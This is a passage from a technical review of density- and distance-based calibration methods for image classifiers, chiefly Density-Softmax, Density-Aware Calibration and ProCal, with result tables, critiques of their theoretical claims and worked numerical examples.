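| Density-Softmax | 0.010 / 0.060 | 0.038 / 0.089 | 0.019 / 0.042 |

Density-Softmax has the lowest ECE on all three corrupted test sets, but its lead over SNGP is only 0.003 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It is never the best on clean images. Its clean ECE on CIFAR-100 is about twice that of the other three methods, though less than half that of the plain network.

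The accuracy results are similar. Density-Softmax classified 79.2% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 77.9% for the ensemble and 76.1% for the plain network. The ensemble was more accurate on all three clean test sets, by 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by less on the others. It was also slightly more accurate on corrupted ImageNet images (44.9% against 44.6%).

Bui and Liu also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. The shift is milder and more natural than artificial corruption. Density-Softmax had an ECE of 0.016, against 0.025 for the ensemble and 0.064 for the plain network, but the ensemble was again more accurate (92.2% against 91.6%).

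For new classes, they used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well networks trained on CIFAR-100 separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images and from house numbers. Like AUROC, this measure has a maximum of 1, but the score for random guessing depends on the mix of images, so the two columns below can't be compared.

| Method | CIFAR-10 as OOD | House numbers as OOD |
|---|---|---|
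| Plain network | 0.745 | 0.882 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.780 | 0.888 |
| SNGP | 0.801 | 0.923 |
| Density-Softmax | 0.804 | 0.910 |

Density-Softmax improves on the plain network in both cases, but SNGP is about as good on CIFAR-10 and better on house numbers.

None of the methods in these comparisons used temperature scaling. Bui and Liu excluded it because, unlike Density-Softmax, it requires held-out data. That is fair when only training data is available, but most practitioners have some held-out data, and for them the relevant comparison is with a plain network after temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues reached a median ECE of 0.05 with temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with a mean of 0.060 for Density-Softmax. This suggests that a single well-chosen temperature could achieve much of the same improvement, although the two figures are not directly comparable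 because the networks differed and one figure is a median and the other a mean.

The rule also affected DDU, a method that measures feature density separately and relies on temperature scaling to calibrate its softmax. Without that step, DDU's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.153, the same as the plain network's. This shows little about how DDU performs when used as intended.

### Where the improvement comes from

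Density-Softmax adds the gradient penalty and the multiplier to the plain network and refits its last layer. Removing the penalty raises the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.060 to 0.086. The plain network's ECE is 0.153, so the multiplier and the refit together reduce it by 0.067, and the penalty reduces it by a further 0.026. Without the penalty, Density-Softmax is only about as well calibrated on these images as the deep ensemble, whose ECE is 0.087. The ensemble's networks were not trained with the penalty either, and adding it might have improved them.

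In an earlier version of the paper, the first step trains the network without the penalty, which allows a similar comparison on the other datasets. The table gives accuracy and ECE on corrupted images.

| Dataset | Plain network | Density-Softmax, earlier version without penalty | Density-Softmax, final version with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1%, 0.153 | 77.0%, 0.086 | 79.2%, 0.060 |
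| CIFAR-100 | 51.4%, 0.239 | 52.4%, 0.102 | 54.7%, 0.089 |
| ImageNet | 40.5%, 0.103 | 41.0%, 0.050 | 44.6%, 0.042 |

The version without the penalty achieves 72% to 91% of the reduction in ECE, but only 12% to 30% of the gain in accuracy. The penalty therefore seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy, and the multiplier and refit for most of the improvement in calibration. This comparison is less reliable than a proper ablation because other settings may have changed between versions. For example, SNGP's results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also improved, from 0.090 to 0.078.

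Bui and Liu's results, from one comparison for each component, are also consistent with the penalty improving accuracy on corrupted images and the density function improving calibration. Without the penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest defocus blur fell from 91.2% to 78.6%. Without the density function, ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.01 to 0.03.

These comparisons still don't show how much the variation in the multiplier matters. A classifier that is overconfident on every corrupted image would benefit even from a uniform reduction in confidence across all inputs. A good control would shuffle the multipliers among the test images, clean and corrupted together, which keeps their average but removes any connection with density. If ECE on the corrupted images barely changed, the density estimate would be contributing very little.

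There is some indirect evidence that the variation is useful. When Bui and Liu plotted the likelihoods from their CIFAR-10 flow, clean test images had high values, and the values fell steadily as corruption became stronger. Accuracy also falls as corruption increases, so the multiplier at least falls along with it. Their networks trained on CIFAR-10 also gave spread-out probabilities on CIFAR-100 images and concentrated ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the method doesn't simply make every prediction uncertain.

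### The minimax argument

Bui and Liu support the method with three theoretical results. The most ambitious is that Density-Softmax is the best possible strategy against the worst case.

The argument models prediction as a game. The classifier outputs class probabilities for an input, and an adversary then chooses the true label to make the classifier's Brier score as bad as possible. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

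Suppose the street classifier assigns probabilities (0.98, 0.018, 0.002) to car, bus and truck. If the object is a car, the Brier score is 0.0007, which is nearly perfect. If it is a truck, the score is 0.98² + 0.018² + 0.998² ≈ 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. Assigning one third to each class gives (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67 whatever the object is. Any other assignment gives at least one class a probability below one third, and the adversary can choose that class, so equal probabilities give the lowest worst-case score.

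The adversary has no such freedom on in-distribution inputs, because the model can learn from the training data how labels depend on inputs. So the best strategy is to use the learned probabilities on in-distribution inputs and equal class probabilities on all others. Density-Softmax exactly follows this strategy if p(z) is 1 for every in-distribution input and 0 for every OOD input.

The mathematics is correct, but the condition assumes that the density estimator already detects OOD inputs. Feature collapse alone can violate this condition, because a garden shed with nearly the same features as a truck gets nearly the same multiplier. Bui and Liu acknowledge that the method reduces overconfidence only when OOD features have lower likelihoods than in-distribution ones, and that density models do not always assign them lower likelihoods.

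Equal probabilities are also the wrong target for many OOD inputs. A car at night is still a car, whatever label the adversary gives it, and the network may well recognise it. Density-Softmax classified 79.2% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. If its multiplier had been 0 on all of them, as the minimax strategy requires, its confidence would have been 0.10 and its ECE about 0.69, rather than the 0.060 that Bui and Liu measured. The method's good calibration under covariate shift therefore depends on not following the minimax strategy there.

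The multiplier does solve the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, in which a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves outwards for ever. Far enough out, the logits and features grow in proportion to the distance, while a density with Gaussian tails shrinks much faster. Suppose an input has logits (6, 2, 0), and moving it α times as far from the origin gives logits of α · (6, 2, 0) and a multiplier of e^(−α²/2):

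| Distance α | Logits | Multiplier | Confidence without multiplier | Confidence with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2 | (12, 4, 0) | 0.14 | 0.9997 | 0.65 |
| 4 | (24, 8, 0) | 0.0003 | almost 1 | 0.33 |

No fixed temperature can do this. But the guarantee applies only at extreme distances, and the tram that resembles a bus is not that far away.

### Distance awareness

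Bui and Liu also argue that Density-Softmax is distance-aware in feature space. By their definition, this means that a model's uncertainty increases with the average distance between the features of the input and those of the training examples. Uncertainty here is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The proof has three parts:

1. The density p(z) decreases as the average distance to the training features increases.
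2. Entropy is highest when p(z) approaches 0, because all the classes then have the same probability.
3. Between 0 and 1, a larger p(z) always gives a lower entropy.

The proof of part 1 assumes a single feature with a Gaussian distribution. As that feature moves away from its mean in either direction, the density falls and the average distance rises. But a classifier learns to put its classes in separate clusters, for which the claim is false.

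An input in the empty space between two clusters can have a smaller average distance to the training examples than an input at the centre of a cluster. Suppose the training data form two Gaussian clusters of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5 and +5. An input at 0 has an average distance of 5.0. An input at +5 is on average 0.8 away from the examples in its own cluster and about 10 away from those in the other, so its overall average is 5.4.

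| Input | Average distance to training examples | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0, between the clusters | 5.0 | 0.0000015 |
| +5, at a cluster centre | 5.4 | 0.2 |

The density is about 134,000 times higher at the cluster centre than at the midpoint. With equal logits, Density-Softmax would be much less confident at the midpoint. This is the opposite of what the theorem predicts, but it is usually what a user would want. The definition is at fault rather than the method, because average distance is a poor measure of how well the training data cover a point. Distance to the nearest examples would be a better measure.

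A more important limitation in practice is that part 3 assumes fixed logits, whereas two inputs normally have different logits. One photograph might have logits of (6, 2, 0) and a multiplier of 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.84. Another, in a sparser region, might have logits of (12, 4, 0) and a multiplier of 0.4. Multiplying gives (4.8, 1.6, 0) and a confidence of 0.95, so the less familiar photograph gets the more confident prediction. To prevent this, the density has to fall faster than the logits grow, and nothing in the training procedure ensures that it does at moderate distances.

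The experimental evidence for distance awareness comes mainly from two artificial datasets of points in a plane, one with crescent-shaped classes and one with oval classes. In both, Density-Softmax gave the two classes equal probability on a separate cloud of OOD points. On the ovals, SNGP was fully certain about roughly half of the OOD points. These experiments used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each training example and adds them up, and Bui and Liu report that a flow did slightly worse. Points in a plane are much easier to model than the 640 or 2,048 features of the image networks, so the plots illustrate the idea but provide little evidence about image classification.

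### When less confidence means worse calibration

According to the third theoretical result, Density-Softmax never has a higher ECE than the ordinary softmax if the ordinary softmax is overconfident in every bin. The argument is that the multiplier preserves the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same, and is at most 1, so it can only reduce confidence. Because confidence was already too high, reducing it must narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

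The last step fails when the reduction goes too far. For example, a two-class classifier whose logits always differ by 3 makes every prediction with confidence 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95. If its accuracy is 0.90, it is overconfident by about 0.05. A multiplier of 0.5 reduces the gap to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82. The classifier is now underconfident by 0.08, so its ECE has gone up.

The best multiplier in this example is 0.73, which makes the confidence 0.90. Multipliers between about 0.57 and 1 improve calibration, and lower ones worsen it. A density model contains no information about accuracy, so the multiplier would fall in the right range only by luck or after further fitting.

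Density-Softmax refits the last layer, which adjusts the size of the logits to suit the multipliers on the training data. The proof leaves out this refit because it compares two classifiers with the same last layer. The refit probably explains why the method did not become badly underconfident on clean images in the experiments. It offers no such protection on shifted images, because neither the flow nor the last layer was fitted to any. The low ECE on corrupted images is an empirical result for the networks and corruptions tested, and the theorem does not guarantee it for others.

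### Scaling the likelihood in high dimensions

Dividing by the highest training likelihood looks harmless, but in high dimensions it can make the multiplier practically zero for ordinary inputs.

Suppose the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 128 dimensions. The density is highest at the origin, and the density at a point z is that peak value times e^(−‖z‖²/2). The squared length ‖z‖² is the sum of 128 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it is typically about 128. A typical example therefore has a density of about e⁻⁶⁴, or 10⁻²⁸, times the peak. Hardly any examples lie near the peak, because the region around it has so little volume.

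The algorithm divides by the highest likelihood among the training examples, which is lower than the peak. Among 50,000 examples, the one closest to the origin has a squared length of about 72, so its density is e⁻³⁶ times the peak. Relative to this example, a typical one has a multiplier of e⁻²⁸, or less than one in a trillion. At that value, logits of (6, 2, 0) give each class a probability of one third. The problem gets worse with more dimensions:

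| Dimensions | Training examples | Typical density relative to peak | Typical density relative to training maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50,000 | e⁻⁶⁴ | about e⁻²⁸ |
| 640 | 50,000 | e⁻³²⁰ | about e⁻⁶⁸ |
| 2,048 | 1.3 million | e⁻¹⁰²⁴ | about e⁻¹⁴⁶ |

Refitting the last layer cannot fix this. It would have to make the logits about a trillion times larger even in 128 dimensions, and no single scale factor would suit all inputs. Two ordinary examples one standard deviation apart in log density have multipliers that differ by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so a scale factor that suited one would be far too large or too small for the other.

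Density-Softmax can also make the opposite error. Dividing by the training maximum guarantees a rescaled likelihood between 0 and 1 only for the training examples, although Bui and Liu state that range without this restriction. A new input whose features were all zero would have a multiplier of e³⁶, about 4 × 10¹⁵, and the classifier would assign its top class a probability of essentially 1.

Although real features are not Gaussian, a normalizing flow maps them to a standard Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, so its log-likelihoods should show a similar spread unless the determinant cancels it. The published results are hard to reconcile with multipliers near e⁻⁶⁸, which would have made nearly every prediction uniform. The CIFAR networks, which have 640 features, made clean predictions with low entropy and an ECE of 0.010. Either the flows produced much flatter likelihoods than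 this calculation suggests, or the experiments used a different scaling.

The short demonstration code in Bui and Liu's appendix follows the algorithm literally. It takes the exponential of the flow's log-likelihood, divides by the training maximum and multiplies the logits by the result, with no cap at 1. However, their settings for the image experiments include a "scale range", given as −[0.4, 0.3] for ImageNet, with similar values for CIFAR and no such entry for the artificial data. The paper does not explain this setting, but it may mean that they mapped the log-likelihoods to a range between −0.4 and −0.3 before taking the exponential. The multipliers would then lie between 0.67 and 0.74, equivalent to temperatures between 1.35 and 1.49, and a photograph with logits (6, 2, 0) would get a confidence between 0.92 and 0.94. If that reading is right, the correction would vary little between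 inputs within that range, and much of the improvement might come from applying a nearly uniform temperature.

In Bui and Liu's repository, the demonstration is separate from the benchmark scripts. Anyone reproducing the image results should take the scaling from the benchmark scripts, not the demonstration.

A new implementation can avoid numerical errors by subtracting the maximum training log-likelihood from the input's log-likelihood before taking the exponential, instead of dividing the densities directly. If 640 features each have a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical density is about 10⁴³⁸, which is too large for an ordinary 64-bit number, so the division becomes infinity over infinity. With a standard deviation of 1, a typical density is about 10⁻³⁹⁴, which is too small. The computer rounds both it and the training maximum to zero, so the division becomes zero over zero.

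The subtraction doesn't make the multipliers any less extreme, but dividing the difference by a constant τ does:

p(z) = exp((log-likelihood of z − highest training log-likelihood) / τ), with a cap at 1.

In the 128-dimensional example with τ = 128, a typical input has a multiplier of 0.80, and an ordinary input one standard deviation less likely has 0.76. An input whose features have twice the typical squared length has 0.49. Inputs keep the same ranking as before, and the multiplier still approaches 0 far from the data. Using a high percentile of the training likelihoods instead of the maximum is also sensible, because the scale then does not depend on a single example.

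Plotting the multipliers of held-out in-distribution examples before refitting the last layer can reveal two problems. If most multipliers are below 0.01, the scaling has failed. If they are nearly identical to those of blurred or otherwise shifted images, the method will do little more than temperature scaling. The value of τ determines how strongly confidence falls in sparse regions, and in-distribution data are of little help in choosing it. Choosing it well requires some labeled shifted examples, so in practice Density-Softmax may need the extra data that its published algorithm avoids.

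## Density-Aware Calibration: a temperature set by distance to training examples

Density-Aware Calibration (DAC) uses nearest-neighbour distances where Density-Softmax uses a likelihood, and it fits the strength of the correction on held-out examples. Tomani and colleagues designed it for networks that are already trained, so it does not change the weights.

### The algorithm

1. **Choose layers.** Take the output of each main block of the network, the layer before the first block, the last hidden layer and the logits. This gives six layers for an 18-layer residual network and 37 for the largest selection in the experiments.
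2. **Compute features.** At each layer, average the activations over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel. Divide the resulting vector by its length.
3. **Measure distances.** At each layer l, find the distance s_l from the input's features to those of the k-th nearest training example. The experiments used the values of k that Sun and colleagues had recommended, which for ImageNet meant k = 10 with 1% of the training images.
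4. **Form the temperature.** Add up the distances with a weight for each layer: S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L. The layer weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would make the classifier more confident about outliers.
5. **Fit the weights.** Divide the logits by S(x), apply softmax, and choose the weights that minimise the squared error of the probabilities on held-out in-distribution examples (5,000 for CIFAR and 12,500 for ImageNet).
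6. **Apply an ordinary calibration method** to the divided logits.

For the last step, Tomani and colleagues tried several methods besides temperature scaling. One was ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Another was isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function that maps confidence to accuracy.

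Suppose DAC uses a single layer, with w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 2, and the street photograph has logits (6, 2, 0). Its confidence then depends on its distance to the training examples:

| Distance s₁ | Temperature S(x) | Divided logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | (4.29, 1.43, 0) | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | (2.31, 0.77, 0) | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4.8 | (1.25, 0.42, 0) | 0.58 |

The last row shows the largest possible distance. All the feature vectors have length 1, so two that point in opposite directions are 2 apart. If the layer ends with ReLU units, no feature is negative, so the distance is at most √2 and the confidence cannot fall below 0.66.

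The multiplier in Density-Softmax can reach zero, which would lower the confidence for these logits to 0.33. DAC's higher floor does little harm when the input is a car at night, but when the input is a bicycle, it leaves the confidence in a wrong answer too high.

The limit also means that DAC, unlike Density-Softmax, doesn't solve the problem Hein and colleagues identified at extreme distances. The temperature stays below a fixed maximum while the logits keep growing, so confidence still approaches 1. With logits of (24, 8, 0), even the maximum temperature of 4.8 gives a confidence of 0.96.

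### Fitting without shifted data

DAC learns its weights entirely from in-distribution examples. The network probably gets more of these wrong when they are farther from the training data, and DAC fits a slope to this relation. It then extrapolates the same slope to shifted inputs, such as blurred images or new classes, at much greater distances.

Suppose nearly all the held-out examples have distances between 0.2 and 0.4. Two different sets of weights could fit them almost equally well and still disagree about an input at 0.9:

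| Distance | Confidence with S = 0.8 + 2s | Confidence with S = 1.1 + s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

With more held-out data, we could estimate the slope between 0.2 and 0.4 more precisely, but we still would not know whether it stays the same out to 0.9. Tomani and colleagues found that larger held-out sets improved DAC's calibration on clean images but worsened it on the most heavily corrupted ones. They attribute this to overfitting to in-distribution data.

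If distance doesn't help predict errors on the held-out set, the best layer weights are zero. Only w₀ remains, and DAC becomes ordinary temperature scaling. This fallback is sensible, but it can also happen when distance would have been useful under shift and the held-out examples happened not to show it.

### How much a single temperature achieves

DAC always includes a constant temperature, w₀, so comparing it with an uncorrected network overstates what the distances contribute, and the fair comparison is with temperature scaling alone. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over clean images and 18 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The last column shows the share of the total reduction that temperature scaling achieved alone.

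| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | With DAC added | Share from temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 | 82% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 | over 99% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 | over 99% |
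| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 | 62% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 | none |

Across the 11 networks that temperature scaling improved, it accounted for a median of 91% of the total reduction in error. DAC's smaller contribution can still be worthwhile. On VGG16, DAC removed 44% of the error that temperature scaling had left. On the vision transformer ViT-B, temperature scaling increased the error and DAC only reversed that increase, although DAC with ensemble temperature scaling reached an error of 3.34.

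DAC helps most when images are heavily corrupted, and it may make calibration slightly worse on clean images. When Tomani and colleagues added DAC to a more flexible form of temperature scaling on VGG16, ECE fell by 3.83 percentage points at the strongest corruption and rose by 0.45 points on clean images.

Adding DAC to five calibration methods, each tested on 12 networks, lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 with a method that learns a flexible, order-preserving transformation of the logits, where ECE rose from 11.02 to 15.01.

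The results are less favourable on log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. With isotonic regression, adding DAC lowered ECE on all 12 networks but worsened the log-likelihood on nine of them. With temperature scaling, it worsened the log-likelihood on three.

Some of the gains from adding DAC to other calibration methods probably come from w₀ as well. On Xception, DAC reduced the ECE of isotonic regression from 12.93 to 8.38, although distances contributed almost nothing beyond temperature scaling on that network. A fairer baseline for isotonic regression would apply temperature scaling first.

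*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) also shows why a single temperature is an important baseline. It compared several ways of training better-calibrated networks on CIFAR. Their ECEs ranged from 2.2% to 6.3% before temperature scaling and from 0.5% to 1.1% after it, so a single temperature removed most of the differences between the methods, at least on clean images.

Under some shifts, a single temperature does not improve calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks pretrained on satellite imagery. For one of them, a temperature fitted on clear images left the ECE on moderately cloudy images almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration methods fitted on clean images helped under mild corruption but could worsen calibration under severe corruption.

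One possible reason is that some modern networks are underconfident on clean images. The best temperature for them is below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including corrupted ones where confidence was already too high. A correction that varies with the input can help more here, but DAC fits its weights on the same clean data and could have the same problem.

### Which layers and how many neighbours

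The learned weights were concentrated on a few layers, which never included the logits layer. To test whether hidden layers matter, Tomani and colleagues ran DAC with no layers, with only the logits, with their usual selection and with every layer. Distances between logits alone improved calibration, and adding hidden layers improved it considerably more. Using every layer did not always help further, probably because there were too many weights to fit.

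This supports using more than the last layer, but the weights are a poor guide to which layers matter most, because distances vary more at some layers than at others. If distances at an early layer range only from 0.02 to 0.04, a weight of 10 changes the temperature by at most 0.2. A weight of 2 on a later layer, where distances range from 0.3 to 0.9, changes it by up to 1.2. Multiplying each layer's weight by the spread of distances at that layer gives a better measure of its importance.

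The choice of k mattered less. DAC improved both calibration methods in this test at every value of k from 1 to 200, and the recommended values worked best. Each additional layer requires storing another set of training features.

### Lower confidence on new classes

Corrupted images test DAC on covariate shift. To test it on semantic shift, Tomani and colleagues used photographs of household objects from the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks. They measured how well the confidence of networks trained on ImageNet separated these photographs from ImageNet images.

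AUROC is a cleaner test of the distances than ECE, because a single temperature barely changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Adding DAC to temperature scaling raised the AUROC of DenseNet169 from 0.849 to 0.855. On the other five networks, the gain ranged from 0.001 on Xception to 0.043 on BiT-M. Among the ImageNet models, DAC also reduced ECE least on Xception and most on BiT-M.

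So the distances add information about new classes, but usually very little. ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and some of the gain may come from detecting the angles and backgrounds rather than the new classes.

The false positive rates in the same results are unreliable. Adding DAC to isotonic regression apparently reduced DenseNet169's rate from 21.51% to 4.87%, while adding it to the other calibration methods reduced the rate by about one percentage point at most. The 4.87% looks like a misprint, although DAC with isotonic regression also has very low rates on three other networks (5.42%, 9.14% and 10.86%).

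Tied confidences are a more likely cause. Isotonic regression gives many images the same confidence, so there may be no threshold that accepts exactly 95% of the in-distribution images. The result then depends on how the code handles the tied images.

The whole column is also hard to reconcile with the detection errors next to it, so AUROC is the safer measure here. With temperature scaling, DenseNet169 supposedly has a threshold that rejects 5% of in-distribution images and accepts 21.47% of OOD images. The overall error at that threshold cannot exceed 21.47%, whatever the mix of images. Detection error is normally the lowest error that any threshold achieves, yet the reported value is 22.86%.

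### Tests by other researchers

Two other groups have tested DAC, with less consistent results. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, propose a competing method that also gives each input its own temperature. It uses the energy of the logits, a single number that is low when at least one logit is large, and raises the temperature when the energy resembles that of wrong predictions. They measured ECE in percent on corrupted images, with and without DAC:

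| Data | Uncorrected | Ensemble temperature scaling | The same with DAC | Energy method | The same with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.49 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 5.98 | 7.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.83 | 22.21 | 11.97 | 11.92 | 8.99 |
| ImageNet | 6.84 | 7.34 | 5.07 | 4.96 | 5.72 |

DAC clearly improved ensemble temperature scaling on all three datasets, which replicates the original finding on different networks. But it made the energy method worse on two of the three. The energy method has an advantage in this comparison, because its fit uses 100 to 3,500 OOD images from an unrelated dataset, and DAC uses none.

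The second test, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), is closer to practical use. It replaced artificial corruption with natural shifts in eight datasets, such as mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides from hospitals with different staining procedures. Adding DAC substantially improved calibration on the mammograms, worsened it on the tissue slides with two of the calibration methods, and made little difference on three other datasets.

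They found a simpler method more reliable. It applies ordinary temperature scaling after adding photographs of textures to the held-out set, about one for every ten in-distribution images. Each texture's label assigns equal probability to every class, which raises the fitted temperature. This gave the most consistent calibration under shift across the datasets, even though the textures are unrelated to mammograms or tissue slides. When every calibration method used the textures, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

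Using textures often worsened calibration on in-distribution images, and it didn't help when several networks' predictions were averaged. But it needs no stored features or distance calculations, so it's worth trying before DAC. Its success also suggests that much of the improvement under natural shift comes from lowering confidence overall, rather than from identifying which inputs are unusual.

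### Proximity-informed calibration

DAC assumes that distance contains information about errors that confidence does not. The best evidence for this comes from *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines the proximity of an input as e^(−d), where d is the average distance from its last-hidden-layer features to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Proximity is close to 1 in dense regions and close to 0 in sparse ones. The neighbours come from a held-out set, not the training set.

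To see whether proximity matters at equal confidence, they took 504 networks trained on ImageNet and did the following for each:

1. Sort the held-out images into five groups by proximity, and keep the highest and the lowest group.
2. Match images from the two groups that have nearly the same confidence.
3. Compare the accuracy of the matched images.

If confidence already reflected proximity, the two groups would be equally accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for more than 80% of the networks, or 72% after correcting for the number of tests, and most networks were less accurate on the low-proximity images. Xiong and colleagues call this proximity bias. It was larger in transformers than in convolutional networks of similar accuracy, and temperature scaling hardly reduced it.

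Overfitting is a plausible cause. In one comparison, accuracy in sparse regions was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on held-out images, but in dense regions it was only 0.6 points higher. The network has in effect memorised its isolated training examples, and its confidence near them is too high.

ECE can miss this bias. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7, and is right 90% of the time in dense regions and 50% of the time in sparse ones. If the two groups are equally large, the overall accuracy is 0.7 and the ECE is zero. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose the proximity-informed ECE, or PIECE, which divides each confidence bin by proximity before measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy. In this example the gap is 0.2 in both groups, so the PIECE is 0.2.

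PIECE is never lower than ECE, because dividing a bin can only stop errors from cancelling. But smaller bins are noisier. The ImageNet experiments divided 25,000 test images into 150 groups of about 167. In groups of that size, even perfectly calibrated predictions would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 2.5 percentage points at a confidence of 0.8, and about 1.3 points at 0.95, by chance. Many of the corrected networks have a PIECE between 1.5% and 2.5%, so there may be little real error left to remove, though comparing two methods on the same images is still informative.

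Their correction, ProCal, estimates the probability that a prediction is correct from its confidence and its proximity together. It has two versions.

**Density-ratio calibration** separates the held-out predictions into correct and incorrect ones. It then estimates, for each group, how densely its members lie around a given combination of confidence and proximity. Write a for the density among correct predictions, b for the density among incorrect ones, and r for the number of incorrect predictions divided by the number of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence is

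a / (a + r · b).

Suppose the network is right 80% of the time, so r = 0.25. For a photograph in a dense region, a = 4 and b = 1 give a confidence of 4/4.25 = 0.94. For a photograph with the same original confidence but in a sparse region, a = 2 and b = 3 give 2/2.75 = 0.73. Both densities have only two dimensions, so they are much easier to estimate than the density of 640 features.

**Bin-mean-shift** sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence and proximity, then corrects each confidence by half of the gap between its bin's average confidence and accuracy. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.70, the gap is 0.18, so a confidence of 0.90 in that bin drops by 0.09 to 0.81. Correcting only half of the gap limits the damage when a bin has few examples.

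Either version of ProCal can learn any relation between proximity and accuracy, whereas DAC makes the temperature a linear function of distance. But like DAC, ProCal learns only from in-distribution examples. At proximities lower than any in the held-out set, a and b are both close to zero, and their ratio depends on the few held-out examples with the lowest proximity.

Like DAC, ProCal clearly improves on temperature scaling but does not always help when added to other methods. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs in which many species are rare, adding ProCal to temperature scaling reduced ECE from 2.03% to 0.70%. Rare species tend to lie in sparse regions, where the method should help most. But adding ProCal to histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, raised the ECE of an ImageNet vision transformer from 4.7% to 6.9%.

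A harder test used hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes, with every correction fitted on photographs. The uncorrected vision transformer had an ECE of 3.91% on the sketches. Temperature scaling raised it to 7.60%, and adding ProCal reduced it to 2.38%. Adding ProCal to isotonic regression raised ECE from 0.28% to 1.22% but lowered PIECE from 4.24% to 2.73%, so isotonic regression's very low ECE had come partly from errors that cancelled.

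Performance improved as the number of neighbours rose from one, but began to worsen above about 50, when the neighbourhood was no longer local. Xiong and colleagues recommend using between 10 and 50 neighbours.

### Later variants

DAC and ProCal both ignore the labels of the neighbours. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) points out this limitation while adapting DAC to text. If the network classifies a photograph as a car but its nearest training examples are all trucks, those labels are good evidence of a mistake. DAC still treats the photograph as familiar and leaves the confidence high.

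*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) uses neighbours to sort predictions into probably correct and probably incorrect ones. It applies isotonic regression to the first group and makes the second group's probabilities more equal across classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the number of confident mistakes, but ECE was only competitive with that of existing methods.

*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) proves an upper limit on proximity bias for classifiers whose probabilities match the true class frequencies in every small region of feature space. This condition is demanding and is hardest to check in sparse regions.

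Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, extend the idea to detectors that locate cars and other objects in three dimensions. They return to normalizing flows, fitted to the features of correctly detected training objects, but avoid the scaling problem of Density-Softmax. They rescale the log density so that its 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles on the training objects become 0 and 1, and cut off anything outside that range. They then express it as z, the number of standard deviations from the average of a calibration set. The temperature is

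T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · z)).

Here T is an ordinary temperature and s is a fitted sensitivity, which should be negative so that low density raises the adjusted temperature. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, γ sets the largest adjustment. With T = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the adjusted temperature stays between 0.75 and 2.25, and the confidence for logits of (6, 2, 0) stays between 0.81 and 0.99.

Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than standard methods for both a camera-based and a laser-based detector, on ordinary driving scenes and under shifts such as heavy rain or snow. The limits on the density score prevent extreme corrections, but they also give the same score to every object less typical than 99.9% of training objects. The temperature therefore cannot distinguish a car in heavy snow from something that is not a vehicle at all.

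## Other ways to combine density with a classifier's output

Density-Softmax and DAC both use the density score to rescale the logits and output a single confidence. Other methods output the density separately, build distance into the last layer, or use the density to set how far the prediction moves towards equal probabilities.

### Reporting the density separately

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, leaves the softmax alone and gives the user a second number. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), who proposed it in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proceed as follows:

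1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation, to limit feature collapse.
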